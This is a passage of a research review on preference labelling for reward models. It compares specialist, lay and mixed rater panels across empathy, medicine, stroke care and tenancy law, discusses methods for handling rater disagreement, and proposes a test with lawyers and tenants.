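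A language model judge can match specialists' ratings more closely if it gets more guidance. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three communication experts, crowdworkers and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another tries to help. They rated up to nine specific features of each conversation, such as whether the helper gave unsolicited advice. The models also received a few worked examples. The median kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, about the same as between two experts (0.58).

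Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on the features where the experts agreed with one another. Across the 21 features, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.67 for Gemini and 0.17 for the crowdworkers. So a developer who wants a cheap stand-in for specialists might do better with narrow questions and examples than with "Which answer is better?" However, the two projects used different models and texts, so the wording of the question may not explain the difference in results.

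### Emotional support

A supportive answer can comfort someone and still leave them worse informed about their situation. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend cancelled dinner because the friend doesn't care about them. The chatbot can say that being let down hurts, mention other reasons the friend might have cancelled, or agree that the friend is selfish. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these behaviours soothing, reframing and endorsing.

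The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the answers more soothing, but the "friend" endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less, while the "therapist" did the opposite. The researchers then took 90 of these answers and showed 94 American adults one post each with its three answers. Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the 90.

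Although the lay raters had a simplified version of the annotators' coding scheme, the lay majority spotted only 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. False alarms were less common than misses. Where both annotators saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

The lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful (2.73 for the plain answer, 2.87 for the friend's and 2.78 for the therapist's, on a scale from 0 to 4). Preference labels based on impressions like these would do little to train a reward model to score the therapist's version above the others.

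Some of this reflects how hard endorsement is to recognise. The trained annotators' kappa was 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsement, and the 30 instances are the ones they agreed on. Lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement (0.08 on a similar scale). Each answer had only about three lay raters, so a larger group might have caught more of the 30, unless the raters missed them because of a shared bias.

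It is also unclear how many of the 30 instances were mistakes by the model. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly. They did not measure how the answers affected anyone or ask the trained annotators which answers they preferred. The experiment shows that training in counselling helps people detect a behaviour, but not that counsellors' preference labels would penalise it.

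#### When therapists and users agree

When asked for general impressions, therapists may judge answers much as the public does. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), Wang, Cheng and colleagues took 90 questions from a public counselling forum and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that any came from AI. Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also rated them more professionally acceptable.

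The therapists' ratings are weaker evidence because there were so few of them. All 18 of their comparisons favoured AI, but only three met the strict threshold the researchers set because they were running many tests. The therapists who wrote the answers on a public forum may also not have been doing their best work. Despite AI's high ratings, about three quarters of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice given in therapy.

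These results seem to conflict with those of Chi and colleagues, possibly because the raters had different tasks. The counselling annotators checked each answer for named behaviours, whereas the therapists rated how clear, supportive and likeable it was. Someone rating how supportive an answer sounds may not consider whether it takes the user's side too readily, even if they are trained to notice this. If so, a developer who hires therapists and asks only for an overall preference could pay for expertise that barely affects the labels.

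### Medicine

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models favourably and about equally.

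The two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, logic, urgency and harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three answers can be equally easy to follow but differ in accuracy, so only the similar ratings for trust suggest that the lay people missed differences in quality.

The ChatGPT answers that the physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the lay people to understand. This is the same conflict as between the tenant's two answers, and it would be a good reason to consult both groups, but the evidence is weak. Five physician measures, three lay measures and three models make 45 possible correlations, and about two of those would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The lay people were also young (about 25 on average), and half were studying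 for a bachelor's degree.

An older study with more raters is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). It used GPT-3, which is much weaker than today's models, to answer questions from a site where doctors reply to patients. Four physicians sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 lay people judged a selection of these answers and of the site doctors' answers, without knowing the source of each.

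| Source of the answer | Lay people who called it valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

The lay people trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. One published question shows how this could happen. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that a collapsed lung usually causes the problem, and described the drainage tube that treats it. The model's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader without medical training could easily find the model's answer sensible and the doctor's confusing.

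The lay ratings still contain some information about accuracy, since lay people rated the more accurate AI answers slightly higher. The "low accuracy" group included answers that most of the physicians had marked as "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were wrong. The lay people's lower ratings for understanding the doctors' answers are also useful, because some doctors wrote in fragments, and a correct answer is still flawed if patients can't follow it.

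### People with first-hand experience

The non-specialists in these medical experiments were imagining themselves as patients. For *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence* (2026), Tvrda, Burton and colleagues at the University of Glasgow recruited people who had actually had a stroke. The task was close to preference labelling by a mixed panel. 20 stroke clinicians, 20 stroke researchers and 20 survivors or carers each made five choices between a charity's text and one by ChatGPT-4o on the same question. They chose without knowing the source, then guessed the source and explained their choice.

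| | Clinicians | Researchers | Survivors and carers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the AI text | 34% | 54% | 49% |
| Preferred it after recognising it as AI | 12% | 45% | 32% |
| Preferred it after failing to recognise it | 76% | 71% | 68% |

Clinicians and researchers differed from each other more than either group differed from the stroke survivors. A developer who treated "stroke professionals" as a single group would get quite different labels depending on which of the two signed up.

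The bottom two rows, derived from the published counts, suggest one reason for the gap between the groups. Clinicians almost never chose the AI text when they recognised it, but usually chose it when they did not. They may have marked down texts they suspected were machine-written, or they may have disliked a text first and then blamed AI. Either way, part of the gap may have little to do with medical knowledge.

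The comprehensibility ratings nearly test whether specialists can predict what non-specialists will understand. Everyone rated how comprehensible each text would be to someone who had had a stroke. Clinicians rated the charities' texts as more comprehensible than the AI texts, but the survivors' ratings showed no such difference. The groups were small, and survivors can misjudge how much they have understood, so this is only weak evidence that clinicians mispredict what survivors will understand.

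The survivors' explanations are more informative than their votes. One man said he could not rely on long paragraphs because of his memory. Fear had been one woman's strongest feeling after her stroke, so she objected to a text that recommended support groups without mentioning how hard it is to attend one. Survivors liked bullet points for general facts but found them too rigid for advice about recovery.

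People who have lived with a danger can also notice risks in advice about it. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. Experts judged that 81% of answers from four 2024 and 2025 models were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. For example, GPT-4o recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic, to people worried about spyware on their phones. In a survey of 114 survivors, some found the answers "overwhelmingly long" or could not act on them for technical, financial or practical reasons. Some also warned that the advice ignored the risk of provoking the abuser.

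That warning is the kind of contribution Coyne expects from people in a particular situation. But the experts could see the problem too, since they had found critical safety warnings missing from 60% of the answers. The survivors most clearly add a judgment of whether someone in their position could afford and carry out the advice.

### Style and confidence in the 2023 studies

Much of the distrust of crowdworkers goes back to two papers from 2023. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers to 40 everyday questions. Some were short, some had spelling or grammatical mistakes, and some had false statements. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

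The researchers asked 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts" to compare the versions, and converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Based on the crowdworkers' choices, answers with several major errors were rated 1025 and correct but short answers 970. These ratings imply that crowdworkers would choose the answer with major errors over the short, correct one about 58% of the time. The experts' choices gave ratings of 892 for the answers with major errors and 1029 for the short, correct ones, which imply a figure of 31%.

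These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the researchers deliberately left out questions that needed specialist knowledge. A rater could doubt the advice about coffee, for example, without medical training. The gap therefore probably reflects care or general education more than discipline, and a developer might close some of it by choosing raters more carefully and paying them more.

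When the crowdworkers judged accuracy separately, they still rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones (955 against 963). Splitting the task, as Coyne recommends, helps only if the raters for each part can judge that part.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how confident wording affects raters. The researchers instructed models to sound either authoritative or unsure, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found in their own checks, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. Assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward confidence, although the researchers note that better answers may simply sound more assertive. The researchers themselves served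 as the experts, and they knew what they were testing.

More recent evidence is more favorable to lay raters. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot. On average, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of the inaccurate advice. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference. The worst result was for a headache with disturbed vision, where 36% accepted inaccurate advice.

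The two results on tone may not conflict. Many of Denecke and Gabarron's participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, so the contrast may have been too weak to have an effect. The researchers also decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician, and did not vary accuracy and tone independently. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that lay raters are always misled by a confident tone.

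### Missed errors and readers' needs

One way to sort these differences is to ask whether a rater would change their label after learning a relevant fact. Someone who trusted the reply about lung surgery would probably trust it less after learning what causes the condition. That rater missed an error, as did the crowdworkers who voted for false answers. But no medical fact would make a long paragraph easier for the man with memory problems. His preference shows what a reader needs, as do the abuse survivors' complaints about cost.

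Endorsement is harder to classify. Some lay raters would presumably object to it once somebody pointed it out, while others might want a chatbot that takes their side. The second preference would reflect a difference in values, although counsellors may know more about the consequences. Other differences fit neither category. Random inconsistency may explain many of the reversals in MultiPref, and suspicion of AI may explain many of the stroke clinicians' choices.

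How often specialists and non-specialists disagree therefore does not show whether mixing their labels would help. Suppose they choose opposite answers on 9 of every 100 pairs. If the specialists are right about 8 of the 9, replacing their labels with the non-specialists' would add eight errors and correct one. If instead most of the disputes concern clarity and the non-specialists are right about 6, replacing the specialists' labels would correct six errors and add three.

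Most of this research cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses the specialists' judgments as the standard. Chi and colleagues count the endorsements that lay raters missed, and Shekar and colleagues sort answers by what physicians thought of them. Non-specialists can therefore at best match the specialists, even on answers the specialists misjudged. A fair comparison needs a standard from outside both groups.

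Simple pooling would not be worthwhile even with a favourable result. If the specialists were right about 5 of the 9 disputed pairs and the non-specialists about the other 4, equal numbers of labels from each group would split evenly on all 9. Unless the developer divided the task, the reward model would have to learn from other comparisons which disputes are about facts and which about clarity.

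## Experiments that train models on labels from different raters

A direct test of a mixed panel would train two reward models on the same questions and answers, one with labels from specialists only and the other with labels from both specialists and non-specialists. A brief search found no such experiment in law or any other field. Researchers have instead compared labels from different social groups, combined specialist data with general data, and given the same raters more or less help. They have also tested whether to keep or discard comparisons on which raters disagree.

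### Different social groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated each one for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotyping, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a language model without safety filters, so that some would be objectionable.

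Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. (These figures come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating and not the rating itself.)

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Training on women's ratings made the answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings made them about 5 points more emotionally aware than training on conservatives', and the gap between training on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same.

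The make-up of the rater pool has a modest effect on the trained model. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa's.

The experiment doesn't show that any group's labels are better. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may reflect a notion of emotional awareness closer to that of liberal or White participants. Having new raters from each group judge both models would have been a fairer test. The researchers also didn't train a model on an equal mix of two groups' ratings, so the results don't show whether mixing works better than using one group.

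Training on women's toxicity ratings had no clear effect on emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no clear effect on toxicity. This is encouraging for mixed panels, because if the same held for lawyers' and tenants' labels, a developer could make answers clearer without making them less legally accurate. But the raters in these experiments judged each quality separately, whereas most preference labels record one overall judgment.

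### Keeping or removing disagreement

Ali and colleagues found that people who rated the same answer gave it different ratings about 85% of the time. The researchers therefore prepared five versions of the toxicity ratings and trained models on each.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
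| Majority rating for each answer | 15.8 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 14.6 |
| Only answers that all raters marked the same | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority. Having about three times as many training examples can't fully explain this, because averaging leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well. An average preserves some of the minority's view. If three people give an answer 1, 1 and 4 for toxicity, the majority rating is 1 and the average is 2.

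The very poor result for unanimous answers is harder to interpret. Raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 answers, so only about 260 would have been left, and any method might do badly with so few.

Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 24.2 points with the five-point scale, 22.5 with a three-point version and 19.8 with a yes-or-no version. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it again had fewer examples. Still, the result fits the problem with pooled choices, which record that a lawyer prefers the answer with the deadline but not how strongly. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" would preserve some of that information.

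Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about difficult examples. They tracked how well a reward model predicted each comparison during training. The model predicted "robust" comparisons well throughout, got "non-robust" ones mostly wrong, and was close to random on "ambiguous" ones, where its loss fluctuated. The researchers then trained new reward models on the full dataset and on half-size subsets, and used each one to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with a common set of reference answers.

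| Comparisons used | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust only | 41% / 22% | 64% / 18% |
| Full dataset | 32% / 25% | 40% / 21% |
| Non-robust only | 20% / 30% | 34% / 20% |
| Ambiguous only | 25% / 47% | 23% / 18% |

Training on half the data, chosen for being easy to predict, worked better than training on all of it. This is the strongest evidence here against simply adding more varied labels. It conflicts less with the toxicity results than it seems to, because half of the data is far more than 15%, and "robust" describes data that a model can easily predict, which is not necessarily data that people agree on. Many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open preference datasets may have corrupted labels.

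In a mixed panel, such a filter may also remove legitimate disagreement. If only one rater in ten is a tenant and the rest are lawyers, the reward model will mostly learn the lawyers' preferences and assign low probability to the tenants' choices. A developer who records each rater's group can at least check whether a filter removes one group's labels more often than the other's.

The researchers also built a filter from two reward models, each of which picks the comparisons that the other trains on. With one dataset's original labels, the filter raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.6% on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. On another dataset, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.6%. When the researchers reversed 40% of the first dataset's labels, the paired models reached 74.4%, while a single model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%. A model that filters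 its own data tends to keep the labels that fit its existing errors. But both models in a pair learn from the same people's labels, so both would tend to keep labels that reflect a bias those people share, such as ignorance of the deadline.

#### Learning from the amount of agreement

A gentler approach is to keep contested comparisons but ask for a smaller gap in score. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried an early version. For each pair of answers they had the language model Llama-3 70B make ten judgments, and they used the split between them to set a margin m:

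m = |votes for one answer − 5| / 5

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(d − m))))

Here d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. A 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 split 0.4 and a 5–5 split 0. If d is 1, the loss is 0.69 for the unanimous pair and 0.31 for the evenly split one, so training pushes harder to increase d for the unanimous pair.

To test this, three people estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The test was tiny and the disagreement was simulated, but the pattern makes sense, because how far people disagree is much more informative on matters of taste than on factual questions such as whether the law sets a deadline.

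Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used disagreement between real people. They worked with MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each pair. Their method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference appears to be, and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking as well as the choices themselves. For two comparisons with predicted gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first preference should be the stronger, the model assigns the correct ranking this probability:

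P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1s represent a fixed score of zero, which both gaps should exceed. With gaps of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. With gaps of 1 and 2, the model still gets both choices right, but the probability falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53.

When the researchers used agreement among the four raters to indicate preference strength, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, was 3.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

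Two other versions used the raters' identities to compare each person's labels only with that person's other labels. This makes sense because some people work faster than others or say "clearly better" more readily. But the version based on stated preference strength gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and the version based on response times did poorly. MultiPref's raters had to write justifications, which may have made their response times uninformative.

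Knowing who gave a label could still be useful despite these results. Kaufmann and colleagues used raters' identities to interpret the strength of a preference, not to separate experts from crowdworkers. They also didn't test agreement among four experts or among four crowdworkers, so it's unclear whether agreement between different kinds of rater is especially informative. The method also discards ties, as Huang and colleagues' did, so it may lose pairs on which the experts' and crowdworkers' labels cancelled each other out.

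### Specialist and general data together

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset with different raters for different fields. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in other languages. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part, and the final dataset has 40,476 comparisons, 46% of them on general topics. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on one benchmark and 73.7% on another, about 10 points above the best published results at the time.

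The dataset can't show whether the specialists were responsible for the results. Each pool of raters labelled only its own field, so nobody can compare a programmer's label with a non-programmer's on the same answer. The dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor, with longer conversations and different prompts.

Two of the project's rules matter for anyone who repeats the project with a mixed panel. The researchers told the programmers to consider whether code had enough comments to be readable, much like telling lawyers to consider clarity. They also collected three to five labels for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. In a panel of three lawyers and two tenants, this rule would tend to discard the tenants' labels when the two groups disagreed.

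#### A fixed budget of 10,000 comparisons

The study closest to the missing test is from counselling. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, created a dataset called PsyCoPref. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply to a client, such as showing empathy, encouraging self-exploration and avoiding jargon. GPT-4o then scored replies from 20 language models against the principles, and the researchers made preference pairs from replies whose average scores differed by at least one point on a five-point scale. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs and with the dataset's labels on an average of 88.5%.

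The researchers trained three reward models on 10,000 comparisons each. One model used comparisons from PsyCoPref, another used comparisons from a general dataset called HelpSteer2, and the third used half from each.

| Training data | Accuracy on counselling | Accuracy on RewardBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 counselling | 96.3% | 74.5% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 of each | 95.8% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
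| 10,000 general | 85.5% | 88.8% | 87.1% |

On each test, training on the mixture worked about as well as training on the better of the two pure datasets. It scored half a point lower on counselling and 0.8 points higher on general questions, though either difference could be noise. Its main advantage was that it had no weak subject. A developer who cared only about counselling would have gained nothing by replacing half of the counselling data. Similarly, if a legal chatbot is tested only on legal accuracy, a mixed panel of raters will probably look no better than lawyers alone, even if it improves other things that tenants need.

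The experiment only indirectly tests the effect of raters' disciplines, because the prompts changed along with the labels. The mixture therefore combined two subjects rather than two opinions about the same answers. GPT-4o also supplied the counselling labels for both training and testing, and the test paired the best-scoring reply to each client with the worst, which helps to explain accuracies above 95%. The therapists' check suggests that the labels broadly reflect professional judgment, but it doesn't show that they match the labels a panel of therapists would give.

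Reward models can nevertheless learn something from specialist data that applies outside the specialty. In one RewardBench example, a user asks how to remove a spouse's appendix at home. Models trained without the counselling data often preferred answers that complied with such requests, while models trained with it preferred a sympathetic but firm refusal.

#### When combining sources does harm

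Earlier results on combining sources were less encouraging. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on five public datasets covering summaries, answers based on web searches, helpfulness, harmlessness and general conversation. A model trained on one dataset could become less accurate on the others. In experiments with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, the smaller ones performed poorly on diverse preferences, but the larger ones handled them if they had enough data.

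Reward models trained on diverse data also tended to be overconfident. If a 3-point gap between two answers' scores implies that people will choose the first answer 95% of the time, but they choose it only 75% of the time, the model's confidence is off by 20 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues reduced such errors by reweighting the sources during training, so that the model learned mainly what the datasets had in common. This is reasonable if the differences are quirks of each dataset, but with a mixed panel it could suppress the differences between lawyers and tenants, which are the reason for recruiting both.

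Their datasets differed in task as well as in rater, which may be why size helped. A larger model can learn that summaries and conversations need different qualities, but it still has to give each answer one score, so it can't satisfy a lawyer and a tenant who choose opposite answers to the same prompt. In the robot experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the harm from a more varied pool also depended on the reward model's design.

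#### Using specialist labels to weight general ones

If some general labels are useful for a specialist purpose and others aren't, a developer can try to tell them apart. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did this with 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. Their method needs a small, trusted target set, and works as follows:

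1. Give every Arena comparison the same weight and train a reward model.
2. Measure the reward model's loss on the target set.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each Arena comparison had counted slightly more.
4. Raise the weights of the comparisons that would have helped, lower the others, and train again.

One target set consisted of mathematics, science and coding comparisons, partly from HelpSteer3. Their labels came from qualified people or from automatic checks of the right answer. Without weights, a reward model trained on the Arena data had a loss of 0.663 on held-out comparisons of this kind, barely better than the 0.693 that guessing gives. With weights, the loss fell to 0.557. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the correct choice rose from about 52% to 57%.

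Broad public data can therefore serve a specialist purpose better when specialists help decide how much weight each label gets. This weighting improved the result, but 57% is still far from expert judgment. Driss and colleagues ran this test on a small reward model with half a billion parameters, though the learned weights also helped models of up to 7 billion.

They also asked how best to use a limited supply of specialist labels. Loss was lowest when they used 250 of the labels to set the weights and added the rest to the training data. This beat training on all of them, whatever the size of the supply. A firm with a few thousand labels from lawyers might do well to train on most of them and hold back a few hundred to decide which public labels to trust.

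However, the weights probably reflect subject matter more than differences between raters. A simpler rule that used only the text of each comparison, and not who had voted, worked about as well as individual weights. The target set also defined success by the specialists' standard, so weighting tenants' labels by how well they predict lawyers' choices would discard anything that tenants noticed and lawyers didn't. To avoid this, a developer would need a target set that reflected both the law and what readers can use.

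Another of their experiments comes closer to mixing raters, because the prompts came from one pool and only the source of the labels differed. The researchers combined 45,000 comparisons labelled by people with 110,000 labelled by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. Simply pooling them gave worse results than using the human labels alone, but combining them with learned weights gave better results than either source alone. Since one source was a language model, this isn't evidence about lawyers and tenants, but it does show that whether a second source helps can depend on how the developer combines it with the first.

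### Can tools and guidance replace expertise?

A developer could help non-specialists judge better instead of hiring specialists. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the same raters labelled comparisons under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and two answers. In the second, they also received notes that a language model had written about each task, including what a good answer should contain and how to judge it. In the third, they followed a detailed protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. They had to search when a judgment depended on facts, and they made the final decision themselves.

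The researchers added each set of labels to the same starting data and trained a reward model. The average score across several benchmarks started at 71.0 and rose by 0.4 points with the bare labels, 1.1 with the notes and 3.2 with the full protocol. Each condition used different comparisons so that raters wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets of comparisons had scored within 0.6 points of each other. The benefit of the notes alone is therefore uncertain, but that of the full protocol is much too large for this difference to explain.

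Some of the gain may reflect the AI assistants' judgment. But in a related test, letting language models select the data without people raised the score by only 0.1 points, so people and tools together seem to have achieved more than language models alone.

This is good evidence that support improves labels. It doesn't show that support can replace expertise, because the researchers didn't compare supported non-specialists with specialists. Many of the benchmark questions also have checkable answers, which makes searching especially useful. Legal questions can be harder to look up, and someone who has never heard of a deadline for recovering deposits may not think to search for one. A note saying "check whether the answer gives the legal deadline" would solve that problem, so a lawyer with a few hours to give might help more by writing notes than by labelling pairs.

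If the guidance for a mixed panel lists only what lawyers care about, tenants will start to label like inexperienced lawyers, and the developer will lose the tenants' view of what is clear and practical. It would be safer to give tenants the relevant rule and let them decide which answer they could use.

### The missing direct test

A researcher could run a rough version of this experiment with MultiPref by training one reward model on each pair's two expert labels, another on its two crowdworker labels, and a third on one label of each kind. All three would learn from the same pairs and the same number of labels. For each prompt, the dataset also lists the subject and level of degree a worker needed to count as an expert, so the researcher could look at one field at a time. But each field would have only some of the pairs, so the clearest result would probably be about expertise in general.

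A proper test in law could have two tenancy lawyers and two tenants each label the same 5,000 pairs of answers to tenants' questions, under the same instructions. The researcher could then make three training sets of 10,000 labels: two lawyers per pair, two tenants per pair, or one of each. Comparing reward models trained on the first and third sets would test the effect of mixing raters while keeping the number of labels equal. A separate comparison should hold spending equal instead, since lawyers' labels cost more.

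Some further conditions would help to explain any difference:

- **Lawyers who also judge clarity.** If an explicit instruction to consider the reader works as well as adding tenants, the developer may not need a mixed panel.
- **Tenants who know the rule.** Giving them the relevant law before they choose would show how much of the difference comes from missing knowledge.
- **Divided labelling.** Lawyers could judge only the law and tenants only the clarity, with a separate reward model for each.
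- **Lawyers from another field.** Pairing a tenancy lawyer with a tax lawyer would show whether any second perspective helps or whether it has to come from outside the profession.

The lawyers and tenants should be similar in age and education, or the experiment may measure the effects of those differences instead. Each rater should see some pairs twice, so that the researcher can check whether one group is less careful. The researcher should also train each reward model several times, because random variation in training could easily hide a small effect.

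The hardest part is choosing a fair measure of success, one that doesn't depend on either group's preferences. A good candidate is what readers would do with the advice. Each reward model would score, say, eight new answers to an unseen question. Other tenants would read the highest-scoring answer and write down what they would do and by when. Independent lawyers, who didn't know which model had selected the answer, would then check whether the plan was sound. An answer would fail this test if it omitted the deadline or explained it too unclearly for the tenants to follow.

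If 60% of readers made a sound plan after reading the answers the lawyers-only model chose, and 70% did after reading the mixed model's, the test would need about 350 readers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 per model. The researcher could save effort by testing only the questions on which the two models choose different answers, then adjusting the result for how often they differ.

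The independent lawyers should also count serious legal errors separately, because an average would hide them. A model trained on a mixed panel's labels could help most readers act but lead a few into an expensive mistake.

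## Label consistency and cost

Lawyers and tenants who label the same answers will probably disagree more often than lawyers would among themselves, and their labels will cost very different amounts. A developer might take the extra disagreement as a sign of poor work and drop the cheaper raters. That could be a mistake, depending on why the raters disagree and how much each label improves the reward model for its price. There appear to be no published figures for a mixed legal panel, so the evidence on consistency comes mostly from other subjects, and the budget below uses invented accuracies.

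### Why raters disagree

Most disagreements about chatbot answers seem to concern style or the meaning of the request, not mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, took pairs on which raters had chosen different answers, leaving out those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, the dataset labelled by both experts and crowdworkers, and 24% of HelpSteer2, a general dataset. The researchers read samples of them and coded the likely causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. (The table leaves out two rarer kinds of refusal.)

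| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much the reader has to know already | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
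| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes in the answers that some raters missed or minded less than others did. A lawyer's training should matter most here. The row on complexity is the closest to a tenant's complaint about dense prose. The table probably understates missed errors, because a mistake that all the raters overlook may produce no disagreement to code. The researchers inferred the causes of the disagreements from the texts instead of asking the raters, and their agreement with each other was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

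A standard reward model doesn't learn which preferences are contested. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on new pairs. The model trained on majority labels gave an average probability of 79% to the answer it scored higher when raters had agreed on the pair, and 80% when they had been divided.

Training on every individual label should help, because the best-fitting score gap for an evenly split pair is zero, but it lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair, to 67% and 66%. The model apparently couldn't predict from the text which new answers people would disagree about. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer did better. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, it was 16 percentage points more likely to identify the contested one than a model with standard training.

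Contradictory labels may also teach a reward model to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. Liu and colleagues, who developed Skywork-Reward-V2, noticed this tendency in early experiments when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, but they consider it under-studied and give no figures. If the same happens with a mixed legal panel, a reward model that can't account for why raters disagree over answers like A and B might learn to score them on formatting, such as bullet points, instead of on content, such as deadlines.

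### Removing inconsistent raters

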